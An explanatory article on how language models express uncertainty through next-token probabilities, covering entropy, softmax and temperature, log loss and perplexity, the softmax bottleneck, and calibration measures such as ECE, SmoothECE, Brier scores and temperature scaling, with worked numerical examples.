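# How language models express uncertainty through token probabilities, and why the method does not carry over to continuous predictions

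## What does it mean for a model to express uncertainty?

A predictive model takes in data and estimates something missing from them, such as the next word of a text, tomorrow's temperature, or the next frame of a video. The input rarely determines the answer completely. A model can output a single best guess, or it can output a probability for every possible answer. This set of probabilities is called a predictive distribution. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as such a distribution "over future quantities or events of interest". Meteorologists used these forecasts long before current AI, and *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) mentions the Bank of England's inflation report as another example.

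A model "expresses uncertainty" when it outputs a predictive distribution, whether or not it has doubts in any psychological sense. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict text one token at a time and output a distribution at every step. A token is a word, part of a word or other unit from a fixed, finite vocabulary.

### One answer or many

In the sentence "The ___ chases the antelope", adapted from Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra's Meta AI essay *Self-supervised learning* (2021), the blank could be "lion" or "cheetah". If a model outputs only "lion", readers can't tell whether "cheetah" was almost as likely or very unlikely. A predictive distribution shows this because it gives each word a probability.

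Now take a video in which a ball rolls towards a post and may go left or right. For a quantity like the ball's position, the best single answer depends on how one penalises mistakes. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out two cases. If the penalty is the squared error, the best single answer is the mean. Say the ball ends up one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal chances. A guess of "one metre right" costs nothing half the time and 2² = 4 the other half, so 2 on average. A guess of "straight ahead" always costs 1. The better guess is therefore a place where the ball never goes. (If one averages the two video frames pixel by pixel, the result is no better: two half-transparent balls.)

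The other case is log loss, where the forecaster reports a whole distribution and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The forecaster does best by reporting its full, actual distribution, and the penalty it should then expect is the entropy of that distribution.

### Finite lists, entropy and sampling

A probability distribution over a finite list is a set of numbers, one for each item, none of them negative, that add up to one. Language models produce theirs with a function called the softmax, which turns raw scores into such numbers. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the missing word, and ignore the tiny amounts that would go to the rest of the vocabulary:

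| Word | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| lion | 0.5 | 1 |
| cheetah | 0.25 | 2 |
| leopard | 0.125 | 3 |
| dog | 0.125 | 3 |

The surprise of an outcome is −log₂ of its probability. An outcome at 50% carries one bit, and each further halving adds another. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy of the distribution in the table is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If the four words were equally likely, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. If one word had probability one, it would be zero. For a vocabulary of 65,536 equally likely tokens, it would be 16 bits.

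Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the words, not their meanings. An even split between "guilty" and "innocent" has an entropy of one bit, the same as an even split between "sofa" and "couch", even though only the first leaves the meaning in doubt. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in the claims that language models generate, starts from this limitation.

Sampling means picking an outcome at random, with each outcome's chance of being picked equal to its probability. A computer can do this by drawing a number between 0 and 1. Numbers below 0.5 stand for "lion", those from 0.5 to 0.75 for "cheetah", those from 0.75 to 0.875 for "leopard" and the rest for "dog", so a draw of 0.81 yields "leopard". One sample is a single answer and shows no uncertainty, but about 500 of a thousand samples will be "lion", and one can roughly reconstruct the table from the counts.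 This matters because some models provide samples but no list of probabilities, which is not unusual in statistics. Gneiting and colleagues wrote in 2007 that statisticians were increasingly using predictive distributions, mostly in the form of samples.

### Quantities that come in no list

There are infinitely many temperatures between 20 and 21 degrees, so no table can have a row for each. A forecast of a continuous quantity is usually a probability density, which is a curve above the number line. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them, and the total area is one.

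If a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere along a two-metre track, its probability density is a flat line at a height of 0.5 per metre, because the area under the line, 2 × 0.5, must equal 1. The probability that the ball stops within a given 10-centimetre stretch is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For a stretch of one centimetre it is 0.005, and for one millimetre 0.0005. The probability that it stops at exactly one metre must be zero, because that point lies inside arbitrarily short stretches and cannot be more probable than any of them. The same is true of any density, flat or not, because the area under the curve over a strip shrinks to zero as the strip narrows.

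The ball stops at a point that had probability zero beforehand, because only intervals have positive probability here. A reading of 20.3 on a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree can have positive probability, since it stands for an interval of temperatures. Rainfall is a mixed case. Exactly zero millimetres has positive probability because many days are dry, and a density covers the amounts above zero.

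The height of the curve is not a probability either. If the ball always stops within the same 10 centimetres, the curve's average height there must be 10 per metre, but a probability cannot exceed one.

For the ball that goes left or right, the density has two humps with almost nothing between them. Samples from it put the ball on one side or the other, and rarely in the middle, where the squared-error guess put it. With two numbers to predict, the density is a surface instead of a curve, and probabilities are volumes under it instead of areas. The same definition holds for any number of dimensions. A grey video frame of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 10,000 numbers, so a density over such frames is defined on a space of 10,000 dimensions.

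### When the stated probabilities are right

A model's probabilities must add up to one, but they can do so without matching how often the predicted events happen. The usual further requirement is calibration, and weather forecasts are the standard example. When the US National Weather Service gives a 30% chance of rain for Tuesday, it means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch falls at one particular point during a stated period, typically twelve hours (Marsh, 2007, *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*). Neither a wet nor a dry Tuesday proves the forecast wrong, so calibration has to be checked over many forecasts. They are calibrated if it rained on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and so on. Human forecasters can achieve this. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and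 Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that forecasters' probabilities for both rain and temperature could be reliable.

The definition also applies to text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that if a fully calibrated model gives a token a 70% probability, that token comes next in 70% of the contexts where the model made that exact prediction.

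The grouping by equal forecasts matters. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) prefers a broader definition, under which one may take any set of events and check whether the probabilities add up to the number that occurred. This fits how people often use probabilities, to anticipate how many events will happen without knowing which. But the result then depends heavily on the choice of set. A forecaster who announces certain rain on ten dry days and no chance of rain on ten wet ones has predicted the right total over the twenty days, despite being wrong on each day. Grouping the days by stated probability reveals the failure, because it rained on none of the days when rain was called certain and on all of the days when it was ruled out.

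Even under the stricter definition, a calibrated forecast may not be useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster says "30%" every morning. In the long run this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and colleagues call this the climatological forecaster. Its forecasts lack sharpness, which is the concentration of probability on a few outcomes, and they advise seeking the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a similar case in language, where a model that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in text is also fully calibrated.

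### Chance and ignorance

A model might give an outcome 50% for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or missing information in the situation itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The terms derive from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the examples of predicting whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails and guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word, which means head.

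A single predictive distribution mixes uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally plausible. In both cases, the next toss has a 1/2 probability of heads and an entropy of one bit. New data would reveal the difference in knowledge. After ten heads in a row, someone certain that the coin is fair would still give heads a probability of 1/2, while someone who started with no idea of the bias should now give it 11/12.

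The standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to calculate the entropy under each hypothesis and average the results. That average is the aleatoric part, and the rest of the total entropy is the epistemic part. The fair coin has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, while the unknown coin has about 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. But this calculation requires all the hypotheses and their weights, which the final "50% heads" doesn't include. Similarly, token probabilities alone can't show whether "lion" and "cheetah" are equally probable because writers use both equally often in that sentence or because the model has seen too little text about antelopes.

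For a calibrated model, we can at least say what the total consists of, averaged over many predictions. If the barometer in the rainy town falls on half the days, and rain follows a falling barometer 50% of the time and a steady one 10% of the time, it still rains on 30% of days overall. A forecaster who reads the barometer predicts rain with a probability of 50% or 10%, with an average entropy of 0.73 bits. A forecaster who says 30% every day has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The difference of 0.15 bits is the information from the barometer that the second forecaster didn't use. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the average entropy of any calibrated language model is the uncertainty that remains given the full context, plus the information in the context that the model fails to capture. They treat the first part as aleatoric and the second as epistemic. Computing the split requires knowing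 how well a perfect predictor would do, which can only be estimated for language.

The distinction is also less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette, seemingly a game of pure chance, better than the official odds did, and used it in casinos. What counts as chance depends on what one measures. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly call the distinction a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

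Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, considers a case where only two candidate models remain and each is certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the most common definition, the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove, contradicts the standard measure. In Young's example, a hidden bit fixes the answer for one kind of input, but all the training data come from another kind, on which the bit has no influence. The standard measure classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic, yet more training data of the same kind never reduces it, while one observation of the missing kind removes it completely.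 It is therefore safe to call uncertainty "epistemic" only when one also specifies what further data would count.

A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the model can give every possible next token its own probability, which anyone can then check against real text. But as Meta AI pointed out in its essay, nobody can list every frame that might follow a video clip and score them one by one. How much of the method still works without such a list, and what can replace the rest?

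## How does a language model assign probabilities to tokens?

A language model can give every possible next token a probability because the last layer of its neural network calculates a separate score, called a logit, for each one. By that point, the network has condensed the text so far into one list of numbers, the final vector. It also stores a learned vector of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. To calculate a token's logit, the network multiplies the final vector and the token's vector entry by entry and adds up the products.

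### From logits to probabilities

Real final vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the text so far is "The antelope ran from the" and the final vector is (2, 1). If the stored vector for "lion" is (1, 1), its logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. If the stored vectors for "cheetah", "fire" and "dog" are (1, 0.5), (−0.5, 1) and (−1, 1), their logits are 2.5, 0 and −1.

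These can't be probabilities, since one is negative and they add up to 4.5. The softmax function exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only these four words, the sum would be 33.64, and the probabilities would be as follows (rounded):

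| Next word | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lion | 3 | 20.09 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| cheetah | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| fire | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| dog | −1 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The entropy of this distribution is about 1.2 bits.

The exponential turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. The logit for "lion" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "cheetah", so "lion" is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable, whatever the other logits are. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probabilities depend only on these differences. Logits of −7, −7.5, −10 and −11 would give exactly the same probabilities as the logits in the table. A high probability for "lion" therefore means that its logit is higher than those of the other tokens, which might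 all be low.

The network repeats this calculation over its full vocabulary for every token it generates. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 models of 2023 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025. With 200,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, computing the logits alone takes about 820 million multiplications per step. Still, the design is nearly universal. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that even architectures that otherwise differ fundamentally end in one such layer followed by a softmax. Some models vary the design slightly; Google's Gemma 4, for example, limits the size of its logits before the softmax.

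### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. At T = 2, the logits in the example become 1.5, 1.25, 0 and −0.5, which gives the last column of the table. The order of the words stays the same, but "dog" is about six times as likely as before, and the entropy rises to about 1.6 bits. A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect. The top word's probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero, and all four probabilities approach 25% as T grows without limit.

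People usually choose the temperature when they generate text, to make the text more varied or more predictable. At any temperature other than 1, the samples come from a different distribution than the one the network learned, so their frequencies don't reflect the model's original probabilities.

### Why training pulls the probabilities towards the data

A base model, trained only to predict text, learns by minimising log loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A single example only pushes that token's probability up, but when a context recurs with different continuations, the examples push up the probabilities of different tokens.

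Suppose "lion" follows a certain context 70% of the time and "cheetah" 30%. A model that assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10% has an average log loss of 1.10 bits. An even split lowers the loss to 1.00 bits because it avoids the large penalty when "cheetah" appears. Assigning 70% and 30% gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.88 bits.

To see why, call the true distribution q and the model's distribution p. The expected log loss is −Σ q(v) log p(v). Adding and subtracting Σ q(v) log q(v) splits it into two parts:

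expected log loss = H(q) + Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, which the model can't change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p. It is never negative, which follows from the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(v)/q(v) and averaging over q, we find that minus the divergence, in natural logarithms, is at most Σ p(v) − 1, which cannot exceed zero. Equality requires p(v) = q(v) for every token. In the example, the entropy is 0.88 bits and the model that gave 90% and 10% pays a divergence of 0.22 bits on top. (Log loss shares this property, that the true distribution scores best, with the other strictly proper scoring rules.)

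Training moves the model's distribution p towards the data distribution q in small steps. The slope of the average loss with respect to a token's logit is p(v) − q(v), which Godey and Artzi write out for all contexts at once. If the model gives "lion" a probability of 90% and the data give it 70%, the slope is +0.2 and the next step lowers its logit. The slope is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

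In practice q is unknown, and the training text stands in for it. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) notes that the exact minimiser of the training loss is a table of how often each token followed each context in the training data, as a fraction of how often that context occurred. But almost any passage of 20 tokens or more occurs only once, so the table would give 100% to the one token that followed it. A model that reached this minimum would have memorised the training data perfectly and be useless on new text. To make sensible predictions, a network has to generalise from similar contexts, and the derivation above doesn't guarantee that it does so correctly.

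Izzo compared the next-token probabilities of the Pythia models, a family of open research models with up to 12 billion parameters, with next-token counts from their training data. The sample balanced short and long contexts, and rare and frequent ones. On 20% of these contexts, the probability the model gave to any set of next tokens was within about half a percentage point of the probability calculated from the counts. Agreement generally improved with model size and training. On many other contexts the two differed widely. The models had particular trouble with frequent contexts that have many plausible continuations, where accurate probabilities matter if they are meant to express uncertainty.

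### Perplexity

Perplexity expresses the average log loss as a number of equally likely options. If the loss is L bits per token, the perplexity is 2^L. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens, one of them correct, has a loss of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8. The distribution over "lion", "cheetah", "fire" and "dog" would give a perplexity of about 2.3 if each word occurred as often as the model predicted.

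Kadav and colleagues stored the output layer of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, in four-bit instead of sixteen-bit numbers. The simplest rounding method worsened the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.65 to 40.57. Perplexity rose only to 16.28 when they shifted all logits by a common amount before rounding, which doesn't change any probability in the original model.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. The reasoning is that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a lower log loss means a shorter file. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examines OpenAI's figures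 for 13 base models on a fixed set of OpenAI's code. In those figures, the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Comparing scores between model families is harder. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that different datasets and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) produce different scores. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 2^−100. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 50 tokens, its loss is 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 4. With 25 tokens, the other model's loss is 4 bits per token and its perplexity is 16, although both models predicted the passage equally well.

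The measure also covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. Reinforcement learning rewards things other than matching text frequencies, so the argument from log loss does not apply to that stage.

### From tokens to passages

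The chain rule of probability turns next-token probabilities into the probability of a whole passage:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. If "lion" has a probability of 0.6 after "The antelope ran from the", "and" has 0.2 after that, and "escaped" has 0.1 after that, the continuation "lion and escaped" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012.

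With gpt-oss's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are about 10^106 possible passages of 20 tokens. The model can score one passage without listing the others. It computes a distribution over the vocabulary for each of the 20 positions, about four million probabilities in total, and multiplies the 20 that correspond to the passage's tokens. The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) contrast this with models that score entire texts and then have to divide by a sum over all texts. No general method can compute that infinite sum, whereas a model that works token by token only sums over its vocabulary.

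Texts can have any length, so the vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end. In the notes' simplest example, the only letter is "a". If a model stops with probability 1/2 at every step, a text of n letters has probability 2^−(n+1), and the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to one. A model can thus distribute its probability exactly over infinitely many outcomes, provided it reaches each one through choices among finitely many options. But the probabilities of the texts that end don't always add up to one. If the chance of stopping were 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the model would have a more than 50% chance of never stopping.

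A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so one can read off the probability that the next token is "lion". The probability that an antelope in a story survives to the end is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories in which it survives, and there are far too many to add up. One can only estimate it, for example by generating a few hundred stories and counting those in which the antelope survives.

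### What the finite vocabulary provides

The denominator of the softmax is a sum with one term for each token in the vocabulary. A computer can calculate the whole sum, so the probabilities are exact for the given logits, and sampling draws each token with exactly its assigned probability.

The tokens in the list also have no built-in order or distance between them. No words lie between "lion" and "fire", so a model can assign high probability to both without assigning any to something in between. The distribution doesn't have to have one peak or follow any other preset shape.

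Finally, the model assigns probabilities to the same list of tokens in every context. A probability of 0.6 is always 60% of the total shared among those tokens, so it is meaningful to average log losses over a whole book or to group all the predictions made with 60% probability. This holds only while the vocabulary is fixed, as the two tokenizers above show.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that does not choose its output from a fixed list. The researchers wanted to generate several tokens per step, but a vocabulary of all four-token phrases would have been too large, since 32,768 tokens give 2^60 phrases, about a billion billion. They instead encoded each group of four tokens as a vector of continuous numbers and trained a model to predict the next vector. It performed comparably to strong conventional models with less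 computation. Although the data were still text, the softmax no longer applied because the output was now a point in a continuous space, so the model could produce samples but no explicit probabilities. Perplexity and the ordinary temperature setting require those probabilities, so the researchers had to develop substitutes for both.

### The softmax bottleneck

A model can't produce every possible distribution over its vocabulary, because it computes all the logits from one much shorter vector. In the two-number example, "lion" and "cheetah" can tie only if the second entry of the final vector is zero. If the first entry is h, the logits are then h for both cats, −h/2 for "fire" and −h for "dog". When the cats are the most likely tokens, h is positive, so "fire" must be more likely than "dog". So no input text could make this network output 45% for "lion", 45% for "cheetah", 8% for "dog"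 and 2% for "fire".

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed in general how the size of a model's final vector limits the probabilities it can assign. The model's logits form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. If the final vector has D entries, the table has rank at most D, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same D rows. If the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above D + 1, the model must get at least one context wrong. The paper hypothesized that natural language needs a high rank, which would be a serious problem for models with a few thousand entries in the final vector and a hundred thousand tokens in the vocabulary.

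Later results suggest that the limit has little effect on the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which matter most. Godey and Artzi prove that two entries are enough, with suitable weights, to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this to a fairly large number of top tokens, even when the output layer's weights are random. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports experiments in which performance suffered noticeably only when the rank of the output layer fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

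Izzo tested the hypothesis by fitting a table of rank 2,560 to the next-token counts for about 84,000 contexts. The table matched those counts far more closely than even the largest Pythia models did, so the rank limit can't explain most of those models' errors on that sample. It is not known whether the same would hold for the roughly 300 billion predictions made in training.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) traces some errors in the probabilities of unlikely tokens to the bottleneck. Even tiny errors add up over many tokens. If 200,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, their total is 2% per step, and a 100-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Text generators therefore often exclude the least likely tokens before sampling.

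The bottleneck may also slow down learning, even at a width large enough to express the right probabilities. The corrections p(v) − q(v) pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the network, and Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of their magnitude is lost on the way in several model families. They trained eight models with the same two-billion-parameter design, varying only the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss with only a sixteenth of the training text, and raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still gave a visible gain.

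## How is the calibration of token probabilities measured?

Researchers first decide which of a language model's probabilities to check. They then run the model on text it was not trained on and compare each prediction with the token that actually comes next.

The most common choice is the confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its own top answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated in this sense if, for every value p,

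P(top answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Full calibration is stricter because it covers the probabilities of all tokens, not only the most likely one. Suppose a model gives "lion" 60%, "cheetah" 30% and "dog" 10% in a thousand contexts, and "lion" follows in 600 of them, "cheetah" in 100 and "dog" in 300. The 60% confidence in "lion" is correct, but the other two probabilities are wrong.

With 200,000 probabilities per prediction, a model practically never outputs the same distribution in two contexts, so there are no groups of identical predictions whose outcomes could be counted. Most studies therefore measure confidence calibration, and the checks on whole distributions are indirect.

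### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The exact same confidence value rarely recurs, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the idea to tables that meteorologists made around 1920.

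The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Take 100 predictions in two bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
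| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by eight percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't show this because it averages the absolute values of the gaps.

### Weaknesses of ECE

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74. The ECE falls to 0.04 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on tools for inspecting model outputs, shows a reliability diagram for a breast cancer classifier that changes considerably when the number of bins goes from 8 to 10.

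Tiny changes in the predictions can affect the ECE as much. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Now raise the confidence to 0.7001 where the answer is right and lower it to 0.6999 where it is wrong. If a bin boundary lies at 0.7, one bin contains only right answers and the other only wrong ones, and the ECE jumps to 0.42. Grouping predictions by exact confidence instead of using bins produces the same jump. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies these discontinuities and describes ECE as by far the most common measure of calibration.

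Small samples push the ECE up. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8, it will often get seven or nine right instead of eight. The ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these deviations can't cancel between bins. The expected gap is about 0.10 with ten predictions in the bin and 0.01 with a thousand. Narrower bins let fewer real errors cancel, but they add more spurious error because each bin holds fewer predictions.

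The usual ECE also depends only on the top answer, so it would be zero for the model that swapped the probabilities of "cheetah" and "dog".

Finally, like calibration, ECE does not measure sharpness. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, a model that always predicts "the" with 5% confidence has an ECE of zero.

### What SmoothECE changes

Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE replaces the bins with a weighted average. A prediction's residual is its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its confidence. At every point on the confidence scale, the method averages the residuals of all predictions, giving nearby ones more weight according to a bell curve. It then averages the absolute values of these smoothed residuals over the scale, with more weight where there are more predictions.

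The user doesn't have to choose the width of the bell curve. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that a wider curve never increases the measured error, so exactly one width equals the error it produces, and the method uses that width.

For the 100 predictions in the table, SmoothECE is about 0.077, close to the ECE. For the model with confidences of 0.7001 and 0.6999, SmoothECE is about 0.006, while the ECE is 0.42. The "distance to calibration" is roughly the smallest average change to the stated probabilities that would make them calibrated. In general, SmoothECE lies between half this distance and twice its square root, so a tiny change in the predictions can no longer turn a nearly perfect score into a very bad one.

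(The name is ambiguous. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another "smooth ECE", which smooths the outcomes instead of the residuals and uses a fixed width of 0.01.)

Bins remain reasonable when a forecaster uses only a few values, as in Błasiok and Nakkiran's example of Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%, where each value can have its own bin. Like ECE, SmoothECE covers only a language model's top answer and gives a perfect score to a model that always states the base rate. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises SmoothECE diagrams for showing calibration but not sharpness, and proposes diagrams that show both.

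### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report the true probabilities, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty. Log loss is strictly proper, as shown in the previous section.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is another strictly proper rule. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. (For more than two outcomes, one adds up the squared differences for all of them.)

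If the event is "the top answer is right", the 100 predictions have a Brier score of 0.194. This number splits exactly into two parts:

- The calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007.
- The other part is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.187. It is lower when the groups' accuracies are closer to 0 or 1, so it rewards sharpness.

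A model that assigned every answer a probability of 0.74, the overall accuracy, would have a calibration part of zero and a second part of 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. Its total would be slightly lower, and therefore better, than the first model's 0.194. The first model gives safer answers higher probabilities than riskier ones, but its miscalibration raises the score slightly more than this distinction lowers it. If it assigned probabilities of 0.80 and 0.65 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, its score would be 0.187, better than the constant model's 0.192.

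An obvious alternative is to reward a forecaster with the probability it gave to what happened. This rule is not proper. Suppose "lion" follows 70% of the time and "cheetah" 30%:

| Stated probability of "lion" | Average reward (raw probability) | Average Brier score | Average log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
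| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

Both penalties are lowest at the true probability of 70%, but the reward keeps rising up to 100%, so a model trained on the reward would learn to put all its probability on the more likely word.

Log loss and the Brier score differ most for rare outcomes. If one model gave the token that came next a probability of one in a thousand and another gave it one in a million, their Brier penalties are almost identical, 0.998 and 0.999998. Their log losses are about 10 and 20 bits. This matters for text, where most tokens in the vocabulary are unlikely at any given step. (Proper scoring rules also exist for continuous outcomes, such as the continuous ranked probability score and the energy score.)

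### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct a miscalibrated model is to divide all its logits by a temperature T, as in text generation, but with T fitted to held-out examples. Guo and colleagues introduced this use of temperature in 2017. They kept the network fixed and picked the T that gave the lowest log loss. If a model gives "lion" 90% and "cheetah" 10% when the true frequencies are 70% and 30%, the best T is about 2.6, which changes the model's probabilities to 70% and 30%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

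"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" tested temperature scaling on image and document classifiers, most of which had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10% before scaling. One of the worst was a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A method that gave each class its own scale and offset did no better, and one that mixed the logits of all classes overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

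Guo and colleagues suggested that the overconfidence arises because a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can lower its training loss further by raising its confidence. This can improve accuracy on new data while making the probabilities less well calibrated.

However, a single temperature either lowers every confidence or raises every one, so it cannot correct errors in both directions. In the example with 100 predictions, it could not fix both the confidence of 0.9, which was too high, and the confidence of 0.6, which was too low.

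### Checks on the whole distribution

Two checks use all the token probabilities without needing to find identical distributions. The first compares average entropy with average log loss. When a fully calibrated model outputs a given distribution, the next tokens occur with exactly those frequencies, so their average surprise equals the distribution's entropy. Log loss and entropy must therefore be equal when averaged over all contexts, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show. If a model assigns 90% and 10% to two tokens whose true frequencies are 70% and 30%, its log loss is 1.10 bits but its entropy is only 0.47 bits, which shows that it is overconfident.

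Equal average entropy and log loss don't prove that a model is calibrated, because errors can cancel. Suppose that in half of all contexts a model gives "lion" 80% and "cheetah" 20%, but "lion" follows only 70% of the time. In the other half it gives "fire" 80% and "smoke" 20%, and "fire" follows 90% of the time. Entropy and log loss both average 0.72 bits. The ECE is zero, since the model gives each of its top answers 80% and they are right 80% of the time overall. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, found only a small difference between the two averages for recent base models and warned that this comparison is not a test of calibration.

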